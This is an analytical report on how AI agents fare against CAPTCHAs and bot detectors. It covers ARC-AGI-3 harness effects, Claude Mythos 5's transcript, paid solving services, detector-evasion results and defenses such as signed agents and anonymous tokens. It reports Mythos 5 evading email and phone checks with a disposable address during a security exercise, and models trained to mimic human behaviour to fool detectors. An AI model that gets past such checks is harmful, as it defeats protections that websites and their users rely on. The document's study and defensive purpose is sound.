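Smaller and cheaper models still scored far lower in the fall of 2026: 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 5.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 10.1% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player. ARC Prize had expected that even models that finished a game would need much more exploration than people.

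ARC Prize concludes that Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and reach its goal without instructions. It considers this progress toward generalization but not proof of human-level general intelligence. The games are small and deterministic, and each level has a definite solution. Many real tasks have none of these properties.

### What the model remembers between moves

The same Astra model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games. The two setups differed mainly in what the harness kept between moves.

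A reasoning model usually works through a problem in hidden text before it acts. The Standard harness discards this text after every move and keeps only the model's visible reply, where the model can write notes for later. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction, summarizing older parts of a long conversation to make room for new ones.

OpenAI had already identified the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move. It could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the ideas it had been testing. For example, a record of a click does not show whether the model expected it to move a character or select it, so the model can learn little from the result.

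That harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames would fit. A player that needed several hundred actions to finish a game would lose most of the frames it had seen, including those from the opening level, which was meant to introduce the basic rule.

When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no other change, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

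The effect was even stronger for Astra. The next table shows its scores on the semi-private games at each reasoning setting, from no private reasoning to the maximum.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

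A higher reasoning setting hardly helped Astra when its reasoning was preserved. In the Standard harness, it did worse on the low setting than with no private reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes its thoughts in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on the low setting moves some of them into private reasoning, which the harness deletes.

Astra's notes in the Standard harness were very compact. One read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan to change the lengths of two mechanisms in colors 8 and 10. But a plan like this doesn't record why the model chose it or which other ideas it has ruled out.

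ARC Prize argues that a general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and that a common harness makes comparisons between developers fairer. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, and that they do so in its products. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts differences between providers "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

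The Provider Adapter harness is the better guide to what an attacker could do, because an attacker can choose any software. It is also closer to the conditions people play under, since they remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness measures how well a model performs without most of that memory. The choice of harness also affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness but behind it in overall best score.

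A harness can also let the model write programs. In tu93, a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. It also compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize notes that the people in its study had no such tools.

Extra software doesn't help with every game. In early tests with Claude Opus 4.6, a harness from Duke University raised the score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1% but left the score on another at 0%. The researchers had built the harness using only three of the public games.

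### Numbers instead of pictures

People saw the games as colored pictures on a screen, but the models received them as text. The technical report describes each frame as a grid of colored cells and states that the designers wanted the difficulty to come from reasoning rather than perception. According to ARC Prize's developer documentation, programs receive each cell as a whole number from 0 to 15. OpenAI confirms that its models got only a text version of each frame. ARC Prize also accepts models that cannot process images.

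ARC-AGI-3 scores are therefore not evidence that a model copes well with unfamiliar pictures. The harness supplies the contents of every cell, so the model doesn't have to find a faint outline or read a grid from a screenshot, as Claude did with the Bingo puzzle. It also selects a cell by exact coordinates, so it can't miss the target by a few pixels as it might when dragging a slider.

Text has a disadvantage too. If the grid is written row by row, two cells that touch vertically are 64 numbers apart, and the model has to work out a shape that a person would see immediately. This may have contributed to the low scores at launch, but the large improvement with the Duke harness suggests that the input format was not the main obstacle, at least in that game.

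Agents using other software have also done well without pictures. Strands Agents, a developer of agent software, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% without ever using a screenshot. The harness stored each grid as a text file and provided basic tools for searching files and running commands.

OpenAI mentions two games that GPT-5.6 Sol played from the screen. The model finished *Pokémon FireRed* with a harness that supplied only images, and completed a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, released after the model's training cutoff. These results are better evidence about vision, but both games belong to well-known series, so the model probably already knew many of their rules.

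The ARC-AGI-3 results mainly weaken the case for basing CAPTCHAs on unusual rules. The best models can now discover a rule when they have an exact description of the scene, and CAPTCHAs normally come with instructions. A strange rule is therefore unlikely to stop them if the picture is easy to read. An effective CAPTCHA would need a picture that is hard to read, a task that requires precise movements, or a short time limit.

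### New games in a familiar format

By September 2026, developers had had plenty of time to learn the format. ARC Prize released three preview games in July 2025 and published the public set of 25 at launch. Players and programs had completed more than a million runs by the time ARC Prize analyzed GPT-5.5. By the end of July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several agents with self-reported scores of 99% or more on the public games.

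The private games may therefore have been new to Astra even though the format was not. Each game has its own rule, but all share the same grid, controls and structure. A model that has practiced on similar games could learn to try every key at the start and to expect an easy first level that later levels build on. A private game is therefore more novel than a new instance but less novel than a completely new format.

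ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with its earlier tests. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning matched numbers to colors correctly, although the prompt didn't mention this mapping. This suggests that the model's training data included many ARC tasks. A developer could also train a model on imitation games without seeing any of the private games.

It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI did this for Astra. OpenAI states in *GPT-6 Astra* that the two changed settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this statement is about the harness, not the model's training data.

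Results from the Kaggle competition show that a weaker model can score highly with preparation for the format. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built around a compressed open model that ran offline on a single graphics card. The agent tests its ideas in short series of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games, though Frieder trained one version of the model on recordings of the agent's earlier work. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of many design choices.

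Familiarity is unlikely to explain all of the progress. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without further training. Astra still had to discover the rules of each private game, and it usually did so in fewer actions than people who succeeded. If ARC Prize kept its fully private set secure, leaked games cannot explain the competition's winning score of 72.56% either. The human participants also had some practice, since they tried about nine games per session and many had presumably played video games before.

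A stricter test would combine new rules with an interface that developers had never seen. ARC-AGI-3 came closest to this at launch, but the harness used for most of those games discarded the models' reasoning, so the scores below 1% probably understate what those models could do. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Its first scores for existing models, in a harness that preserves their reasoning, would help to distinguish the ability to learn new rules from practice with a particular kind of game.

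## GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5 in front of CAPTCHAs

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which it received as text. On 7 September 2026, Sharif Shameem of OpenAI showed the model completing all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a game by the web designer Neal Agarwal in which people solve mock CAPTCHAs by looking at a web page. Two days later, a reader of a transcript released by Anthropic pointed out that Claude Mythos 5 had struggled for long stretches with ordinary CAPTCHAs. The security expert Bruce Schneier presented the two reports together in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) and concluded that it was "hard to know what to believe right now".

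The reports conflict less than they seem to, because Mythos 5 also got through eventually, but the long time it took still needs explaining.

### Forty-eight levels

The early levels resemble familiar CAPTCHAs and the later ones become small games, according to the Chinese technology report *Astra 非机器人验证 48 关全通，再见 reCAPTCHA！* (郑, 2026). Players who commented on Schneier's post described several levels. In level 4, the player selects the squares that contain a vegetable. One player with a background in biology could find no consistent rule, while another learned by trial and error that the correct squares were the carrot, the onion and the corn. One player found that starting in the center was the wrong opening in the tic-tac-toe level. Level 21 requires a diamond pickaxe, an item from the game *Minecraft*, so it helps to know how to make one. Another level is a "Where's Waldo" search for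 one figure in a crowded picture.

Two other levels depend on what happens over time. In a parking level, the player can see where the car is but has to remember which moves brought it there. In a rhythm level, the screen may keep changing while the model reasons, so a correct action can come too late.

Lausson (2026), in *« Je ne suis pas un robot »*, attributed the result to an OpenAI engineer on the day of the demonstration. 郑 notes that Shameem's video does not show the full harness, or whether Astra worked only from pixels. If the harness also supplied the page's code, Astra could have read objects' positions instead of finding them in the picture. It might also have written a short program to press keys in rhythm. Either would make the result weaker evidence about vision. The game is also public, and at least one player looked up help for it, so Astra may have trained on solutions.

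Completing every level does not show how often single attempts succeed. A model that passed each level 95% of the time would get through all 48 without a mistake only about 9% of the time. But a model that failed half of its attempts would finish the game about 95% of the time if it could try each level up to ten times.

### Finding the right spot on a screen

OpenAI's results are easier to compare on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate an item on a screen, such as a button, from a description. OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both without tools, so the error rate fell by about two thirds. If a task required ten equally difficult clicks and the model could not correct mistakes, Astra would complete it 47% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol only 7%.

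An agent can look at the next screenshot and correct a click that missed. 郑 argues that long tasks depend on this check, because one wrong click can open the wrong page and make all later steps wrong. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of longer computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

OpenAI's comparison also lists a ScreenSpot-Pro score of 87.3% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model, so Mythos 5 can probably locate things on a screen better than GPT-5.6 Sol and not much worse than Astra. Its trouble with CAPTCHAs is therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to click in the right place. However, ScreenSpot-Pro does not test whether a model can tell nearly identical pictures apart.

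### What Mythos 5 did

Anthropic confirms that the model was Claude Mythos 5 and that the transcript covers a single run. During a security exercise, the model tried to register an email address and a PyPI account (PyPI is an online index of Python software). It tried many email providers between its 85th and 300th actions, out of 1,881.

According to Dellinger (2026), in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, Mythos 5 could not settle on an answer to a CAPTCHA that required it to pick the shape that did not match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly and questioned its own conclusions. By the time it checked the page, the challenge had expired and it had to start again. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand news account, describes hCaptcha puzzles in which the model had to find the odd animal out. It compared two almost identical crocodiles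 at length, and in another puzzle it looked for the outline of a cat among gorillas. It did read a distorted-text CAPTCHA correctly.

Some of the wasted effort was unrelated to the pictures. Mythos 5 once did not recognize that a CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. It also spent half an hour on further CAPTCHAs after creating the email address it wanted.

Colin Fraser, the data scientist who drew attention to these passages, estimated that CAPTCHAs took up about 95% of the transcript. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) gives the transcript's length as 1,022 pages. Fraser's estimate is too high as a share of the model's actions, because Anthropic's timeline shows the model looking for a phone number and briefly for money between actions 300 and 560, and doing other work after it had registered the account. InternetUA gives a more cautious figure of hundreds of pages.

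The CAPTCHAs and the checks on email addresses and phone numbers delayed Mythos 5, but it eventually registered with PyPI using an address from a disposable email provider that the site had not blocked.

### Correct answers that came too late

A CAPTCHA can have two time limits. The first is on the puzzle, which expires if the visitor takes too long to answer. The second begins after a correct answer, when the CAPTCHA service issues a short-lived code that the website has to check. On Cloudflare's Turnstile, this code is valid for 300 seconds and works only once, according to 郑. A visitor who solves the puzzle but takes too long to submit the form has to start over.

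Mythos 5 seems to have missed both limits. InternetUA reports that it was still rejected after it learned to pass the visual tests, because it reasoned for more than two minutes and its code expired. It got through once it shortened its cycle of reasoning and acting. If this account is right, poor vision cannot explain the later rejections, because the model was already solving the puzzles.

Other models have also failed CAPTCHAs because they took too long. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of reCAPTCHA challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 56%, but GPT-5 did much worse because its long reasoning led to repeated timeouts. In Sivakorn and Gottlieb's live test, Claude Sonnet 5's failures were correct answers that came too late.

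Thinking for longer can use up the time limit without making the picture clearer. Suppose a puzzle shows nine animals and a model compares every pair. At four seconds each, the 36 comparisons take 144 seconds, so the model misses a two-minute limit even if every comparison is right. If two crocodiles differ by a detail that the vision encoder has lost, comparing them again will not recover it, but enlarging the picture might.

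Time limits are an unreliable defense because websites have to leave enough time for slow readers and people with disabilities, while models and their harnesses keep getting faster. A limit that stops a model today may not stop its successor, or even the same model at a lower reasoning setting.

### A model that overruled a correct script

An experiment with simpler puzzles shows more directly when deliberation helps and when it does harm. *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026) reports the Bern study in which a short script beat VLMs at turning the round center of a picture into place. The puzzles came from darknet sites, where many visitors turn off JavaScript, the code that runs in a web page, to avoid tracking. The sites therefore cannot use JavaScript to observe how a visitor behaves and have to rely on the puzzle alone.

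The study covers ten puzzles in each of three formats. In the first, the visitor clicks the one ring that has a gap. The second is the rotation puzzle. The third is a grid of nine pictures, some of which show insects. Fehrensen and Hubler tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.20. They fixed the settings that control randomness, which ruled out OpenAI's newer models because those models no longer allow this.

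The script for the rotation puzzle measures how sharply the colors change at each point along the edge of the center and along the edge of the surrounding picture. If g(θ) is the change at angle θ on the inner edge and h(θ) the change on the outer edge, the script looks for the rotation φ that gives the largest value of

C(φ) = Σ h(θ) · g(θ − φ).

For example, suppose each edge is sampled at eight points, 45 degrees apart. The inner edge has a sharp change of 5 at 0 degrees and a faint one of 1 at 135 degrees, and the outer edge has the same two changes at 90 and 225 degrees. Turning the center by 90 degrees lines up both pairs, and the sum is 5 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 26. No other rotation scores more than 5.

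The script was right every time. The table shows how many of the ten puzzles the models solved, and their average time per puzzle, in three set-ups. In the first, the models had to name the angle themselves. In the second, they chose from eight pictures that the researchers had rotated. In the third, they could call the script and decide what to do with its answer.

| Model | Naming the angle | Choosing a picture | With the script |
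|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 (3.3 s) | 5 (46.9 s) | 10 (3.1 s) |
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | 1 (2.5 s) | 7 (3.7 s) | 10 (3.5 s) |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 1 (65.9 s) | 6 (71.2 s) | 10 (16.5 s) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 5 (13.3 s) | 8 (70.5 s) | 8 (48.9 s) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | 7 (67.0 s) | 8 (106.7 s) | 8 (75.1 s) |

GPT-4o and Grok always accepted the script's answer. Gemini, the best model without the script, sometimes rejected it, so it scored 20 points lower than the script and the weaker models. It still scored higher than it had without the script.

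The cause was a small flaw in the puzzles. The site accepts only multiples of 45 degrees, but in one puzzle the picture fitted best at about 129 degrees. The script rounded this to 135, the correct answer. Gemini detected that the edges did not quite line up and chose 315 degrees instead, which turned the center the wrong way round. When Fehrensen and Hubler gave Gemini the unrounded angles, it accepted all of them. A better harness could show Gemini the exact angle and round it only afterwards.

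Gemini was too ready to overrule the script, and its visual judgement also failed. It detected an error of six degrees but then preferred a picture that was 180 degrees off. Help Net Security, which reported the study on 2 September, said Gemini's "eyes were fine" and blamed only its readiness to overrule the script.

Ten puzzles are too few to show how often this happens, since two rejections in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The study has stronger evidence for the cause, which comes from the test with unrounded angles.

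In the other two formats, reasoning helped Grok convert what it had seen into the required form of answer but did not make its estimates of position more precise. Without reasoning, Grok found the insects but often gave the wrong number for a square, and once named square 10 in a grid of nine. Reasoning raised its score from 10% to 90%. On the rings, Grok's clicks missed the target by an average of 97 pixels both with and without reasoning, although reasoning took ten times as long.

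### Why the two episodes differ

The tasks differed. hCaptcha sells its puzzles as a defense against bots, while Agarwal made his to entertain people. A game can have many strange rules without requiring the player to distinguish two nearly identical crocodiles. If Astra had faced the crocodiles, it might have hesitated too. Mythos 5 read distorted text successfully, which suggests that it had trouble with particular kinds of picture, not with CAPTCHAs in general.

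Time limits and deliberating too long probably explain much of the rest. They account for the late answers and for the improvement once Mythos 5 worked faster. Agarwal's game allows trial and error, so a slow or wrong answer may not hurt a player much on most levels. The rhythm level is an exception, and Astra's success there suggests that either the model or its software could act quickly.

The harness's contribution is harder to judge. Anthropic's run took place in an environment built for security exercises, and the trouble with the new window suggests that this environment was poorly suited to web forms. The model spent half an hour on unnecessary CAPTCHAs because it lost track of the task, which a harness that recorded existing accounts might have prevented.

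Neither run is a typical sample of what its model does. An OpenAI employee chose to show a success, while Anthropic released its transcript because of a security incident, and readers then picked out the most striking failures. Mythos 5's run was also older, since Anthropic first disclosed the incident on 30 July.

### A controlled comparison

A fair test would give both models the same newly generated puzzles in the same harness, with the same number of attempts. Half the runs would have a two-minute limit and half would have none. If Mythos 5 caught up with Astra without the limit, speed would be the main difference between them. Testers would also have to record late answers separately from wrong ones, because both would otherwise count as failures.

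A test of fine visual comparison could show each model two of the animals side by side, first at normal size and then enlarged, and ask in text whether they match, with no browser or clicking involved. Running each model at several reasoning settings would show whether longer deliberation made its answers more accurate or only slower. Repeating the browser test with screenshots alone, and then with access to the page's code, would measure how much the harness adds to performance.

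Testers would need to give each model about 80 puzzles under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between solve rates of 60% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level.

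## Five bot detectors tested against three AI agents

Many websites now use detectors that judge visitors by their browser or behavior and rarely or never show a puzzle. In October 2026, Proof of Human, a company that sells one such detector, compared it with four others. Three AI agents and two scripted bots, which only follow fixed instructions, each filled in a short survey 20 times behind each detector.

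The table gives the results of three of the detectors against the three agents.

| Detector | What it mainly examines | Runs caught, by agent |
|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha | answers to picture puzzles | 16%, 0%, 6% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | the visitor's browser | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | behavior and browser, without a puzzle | 95%, 100%, 72% |

The detector with picture puzzles let nearly all the agents' runs through, while reCAPTCHA v3 caught most of them. But reCAPTCHA v3 missed every run of one of the scripted bots, which was much simpler than the agents but disguised itself.

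### What the detectors measure

hCaptcha assesses visitors in the background and can show a puzzle only to those it finds suspicious. An agent may therefore have passed because it solved the puzzle or because it never received one, and only the first would be evidence about its vision.

Turnstile checks whether the browser shows signs of automation. It has little to find if an agent operates an ordinary browser.

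reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, based on behavior and the browser environment. The website decides what to do with the score, and Google's default threshold for accepting a visitor is 0.5.

Proof of Human's own product combines device information with how a visitor types, moves the mouse and responds. The company earlier published under the name Roundtable. Its paper from that time, *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, gives unnaturally even typing as one sign of a bot.

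### Small samples and an interested tester

With 20 runs, every percentage should be a multiple of five, so some runs evidently did not count. The 16% fits 3 runs out of 19, and the 72% fits 13 out of 18. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 40% and 47% to 90%. Even zero detections in 20 runs is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 17%. The gap between hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v3 is too large to be chance, but the differences between agents are much less certain.

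Roundtable, the company behind Proof of Human, also chose the task and the settings, and it profits if its competitors do badly. Its *Invisible, continuous verification* advertises the product for surveys and new-user sign-ups, so surveys are a familiar setting for it. The company's result for its own product deserves the least weight, because it could have developed the product on similar tasks.

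The catch rates do not show how many people a detector stops by mistake. A detector that rejected everyone would catch 100% of bots. According to the product page, the detector catches 98.8% of agents and has a false positive rate of 0.2%. If 100 out of 10,000 survey participants were agents, it would flag about 99 agents and 20 people. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would flag about 495 people.

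Roundtable's earlier benchmark did not measure false positives. It included 150 bot sessions per detector, and detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Roundtable's own product had the highest rate, followed by hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v3. Roundtable counted an hCaptcha session as caught if a puzzle appeared and the agent didn't solve it. Many agents refused to try the puzzles, although most could easily solve them when they did. hCaptcha's detection rates were much lower in October, but agents may only have become more willing to attempt the puzzles, so the drop doesn't show that their vision had improved.

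### An independent test of the same kinds of detector

In *Broken Gates* (2026), Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues at Florida International University tested AI agents and paid solving services on web pages they had built. Their results suggest that reCAPTCHA v3's high scores depend heavily on the test conditions.

When the same agents ran the same task in different browser environments, reCAPTCHA v3 went from rejecting all 20 runs to accepting at least 18, although the agents' reasoning and behavior had not changed. For some agents, Turnstile's verdict also depended on the environment. The October detection rates may therefore reflect the browsers in which Proof of Human ran the agents as much as the agents themselves. This could also explain why the company had earlier reported the opposite result. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* reported that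 reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect AI agents that used real browsers.

Ousat and colleagues argue that a detector that spares ordinary users from solving puzzles has to trust signals those users can produce without effort, and that attackers can obtain the same signals.

The researchers examined the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one of four bot detection services on 35,786 of them. Of those, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, 25% used the older version with image grids, 5% used Turnstile and 3% used hCaptcha. The true total is higher, because many sites put their detectors only on login or checkout pages.

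### Paid solvers

Attackers who can't build a solver can pay for a commercial solving service. Ousat and colleagues tested seven of these services, making 100 attempts per service on each kind of defense it supported.

| Defense | Services that support it | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 (image grids) | 7 of 7 | 100% | about 50 s |
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 of 7 | 100% | 55 s |
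| hCaptcha, hard | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% | 93 s |
| Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% | 14–17 s |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0–63% | 18 s |

The services charge between 10 cents and $5 per 1,000 solutions, or at most half a cent each. Some use software, some use people, and many use both. Customers usually can't tell which method a service uses.

Making a puzzle visually harder cannot keep out paid human solvers, because they have the ability it tests for. Puzzles that take longer to solve raise the labor cost, but the two services that support hCaptcha charge at most $3 per 1,000 solutions. At that price, someone who solved one hard puzzle every 93 seconds would earn about 12 cents an hour. Probably, then, much of that time is spent waiting, or software does much of the solving.

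reCAPTCHA v3 was harder for the services because it scores the whole visit. An answer that someone produces elsewhere carries little information about the visitor's own session. This protects a website from outsourced answers, but not from an attacker whose own browser session looks trustworthy.

### People whom a visual test excludes

A blind person can't solve even an easy picture puzzle. Someone with a tremor may understand a slider puzzle but be unable to stop the slider within a few pixels of the target, which is also difficult for many agents.

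Websites therefore need an alternative to picture CAPTCHAs, but attackers can use it too. Ousat and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary speech recognition solved audio CAPTCHAs. If programs solve 10% of picture CAPTCHAs and 90% of audio ones, and visitors can choose between them, the picture CAPTCHAs offer little protection.

Accessibility standards also restrict the choice of puzzle. DYNO Mapper's *CAPTCHA Solving Services and Available CAPTCHA Types* cites a criterion on accessible login in the 2023 version (2.2) of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard. At its basic level, a site may not require users to solve a puzzle or memorize something to log in, unless it offers another way or help with the task. The criterion makes an exception for recognizing objects, the kind of task that VLMs do best. A site may therefore ask users to pick out buses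 in a grid of images, but it would need to offer an alternative if it asked them to fold a cube in their heads, as the newly designed Next-Gen CAPTCHAs do.

### Agents that act for a person

A customer may ask an agent to book a hotel or buy shoes. If a CAPTCHA correctly identifies the agent as a machine and blocks it, the business loses a sale. People whose disabilities make a website hard to use may have a particularly good reason to send an agent.

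*Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) separates the question of whether a visitor is a person from whether it is an agent the site allows, which websites used to treat as one question. For a survey, only the first question may matter, since even an honest agent's answers would spoil the data. A shop may care more about whether the order is genuine.

Traffic from AI agents and agentic browsers grew sharply in 2025 but remained a tiny share of the total, according to figures from the security firm Human Security cited in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. These figures may be too low because detection systems can only measure traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026).

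### Judging how a visitor solves a task

Three of Proof of Human's researchers, Mayank Agrawal, Milena Rmus and Mathew Hardy, propose looking at how a visitor reaches an answer instead of whether it is right. In Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, they summarize an experiment in which people and agents did equally well on image grids but differed in how they clicked the tiles, such as how often they changed direction and how many extra tiles they selected.

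The full study, *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), compared 97 people with 150 runs by three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on 30 short tasks. Most of the tasks came from cognitive psychology, such as remembering a sequence of blocks or deciding whether two rotated shapes match. On 13 tasks, there was no statistically significant difference in performance between people and models.

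They then trained a classifier for each task to tell people from agents. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 13 tasks where people and agents performed similarly, classifiers that used only the results had an average AUC of 0.55, while classifiers that used how the task was done reached 0.88.

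An AUC of 0.88 is too low for a website to rely on a single task. If people's and agents' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of people would catch only about half of the agents. Combining three tasks with independent errors would raise the share caught to about 89%.

Agrawal argues in *Guilty until proven human* that an attacker can train a model to produce right answers, but that imitating how people reach them would require reproducing how a human brain works, which is an unsolved scientific problem. If so, process-based detection could keep working long after models can solve every puzzle.

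An attacker might evade the detector just by imitating the features it measures. Rmus and colleagues tested this on three tasks that they could present as text. The classifier labeled at most 20% of the commercial models' sessions as human. For other models trained directly to match the measured features, it labeled an average of 66% of sessions as human, and 90.5% for the largest model.

The imitation did not transfer well. The average fell to 39% on features left out of training and to 20% on a different task. A detector could therefore keep its features secret or keep changing its tasks. Secrecy conflicts with the 2003 rule that a CAPTCHA's security must not depend on a hidden program. Changing tasks is a version of the old defense of switching formats, except that attackers would need data on how people do each new task, not just the correct answers.

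Another weakness is that all the human participants came from one online recruiting service, so "human-like" in the study means similar to them. Someone who uses a screen reader, or controls a computer with eye movements, may solve a task correctly in a way that no one in the sample did. A process-based detector could then reject a real person. The researchers would have to include such users to find out how often this happens.

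### Signed identification of agents

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard that lets honest agents identify themselves, so websites don't have to guess. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, describe how it works in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

An agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check that the signature was made with the private key. If a later request has a valid signature and the same address, the site can apply the rules it has set for that agent, such as allowing it to read pages but not to buy tickets.

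Signing is much more reliable than the older ways of recognizing a bot. Any program can send a false name, and a network address at a cloud company may belong to a different customer next week. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first group of agents the company treats as signed.

But malicious agents can leave their requests unsigned and look like any other unsigned visitor. Meunier and Major also state that a valid signature does not show that an agent is harmless or that a site should accept its request. The standard does not authenticate people either. It helps a website treat honest agents fairly, but the site still needs other defenses against dishonest ones.

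Another concern is who decides which agents get in. Tech Policy Press objects that Cloudflare keeps its own list of AI bots to block across a large part of the web and could use it against a competitor. The draft standard leaves the decision to each website, but many small sites will probably accept whatever their provider recommends.

### Proof of personhood

A website could also ask for a credential that only people can obtain. This avoids the main weakness of visual tests, because better vision would not help a model get the credential.

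Showing an identity document would give the site far more information than it needs. *Problems*, a web page that argues for proof of personhood, adds that AI can now pass checks based on a document and a selfie. It favors a solution that proves a visitor is a person without revealing who they are.

Cryptography makes this possible. In a blind signature, an issuer signs a number without seeing it. Suppose the issuer's public key is the pair (33, 3) and its private key is 7. These numbers are far too small for real use, but the calculation is the same. All results are remainders after division by 33.

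1. The visitor chooses the secret number 5 and hides it by multiplying it by 2³, which gives 40, or 7 after division by 33.
2. The issuer checks that the visitor is a person and signs the 7 by raising it to its private key: 7⁷ gives 28.
3. The visitor divides by 2 and gets 14, which is a valid signature on the original 5.
4. A website checks it with the public key: 14³ gives 5.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the website sees only 5 and 14. Even if the two compare their records, they can't connect the visit to the person, provided enough people use the same issuer.

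In June 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a related system for browsers that it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla (2026) argues that websites now punish people who protect their privacy, by showing them endless CAPTCHAs or forcing them to register. Downes explains that in PACT, a trusted organization called an anchor vouches for a browser session to a moderator, which then issues a token containing nothing about the visitor's identity. Authorized agents can receive tokens too, so PACT is not strictly proof of personhood. According to Manic, it had not gone live by 31 July 2026.

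A credential shows that a person once obtained it, but not that the same person is at the keyboard now. The holder can lend it to an agent or sell it, much as people now sell CAPTCHA solutions. Limiting how often each credential can be used would reduce the damage. The issuer also gains the power to exclude people, such as those without an accepted document or phone. Issuing credentials more freely would exclude fewer people but let attackers collect more credentials.

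### Raising the cost of each attempt

Websites may not need to know whether a visitor is human if they can make abuse unprofitable. According to *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026), this was the original idea behind CAPTCHAs.

Suppose an attacker tries stolen passwords, one in 1,000 works, and a working account sells for $10. Each attempt then brings in one cent on average. The attacker still profits after paying a solving service half a cent per attempt, but would lose money if each attempt cost two cents in total, even if the site detected no bots.

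One way to slow bots down is proof of work, which makes the visitor's computer complete a calculation before the site responds. A person who logs in once barely notices a one-second delay, but a million attempts would take more than eleven days of computing time. In *A History of Human Interaction Proofs*, ramimac objects that proof of work doesn't show that a person is present and so may not replace a CAPTCHA directly. The calculation also takes longer on an old phone than on an attacker's fast hardware.

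Anonymous tokens can limit attempts without wasting computing time. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* describes tokens that only one request can use at a time and that the issuer can revoke by refusing to refund them. Cloudflare and Google are exploring them to limit how often AI agents can make requests.

The right price depends on what the attacker can gain. Two cents would stop the password attack above, but not someone who expects to make $100 by reselling a concert ticket. A price high enough to stop the reseller might also drive away ordinary buyers.

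### Keeping puzzles as one layer

The CAPTCHA vendor hCaptcha (2026) argues that puzzles raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down, not that they must stop every bot. It says they are most useful when other signals fail. For example, an attacker can spread millions of requests across as many home internet connections, so that each address makes only one or two a day. A detector that looks for suspicious addresses then has little evidence to use, but each request still has to get past a puzzle. GeeTest, another vendor, likewise describes the CAPTCHA as one of several controls, which a site should use at critical points rather than alone.

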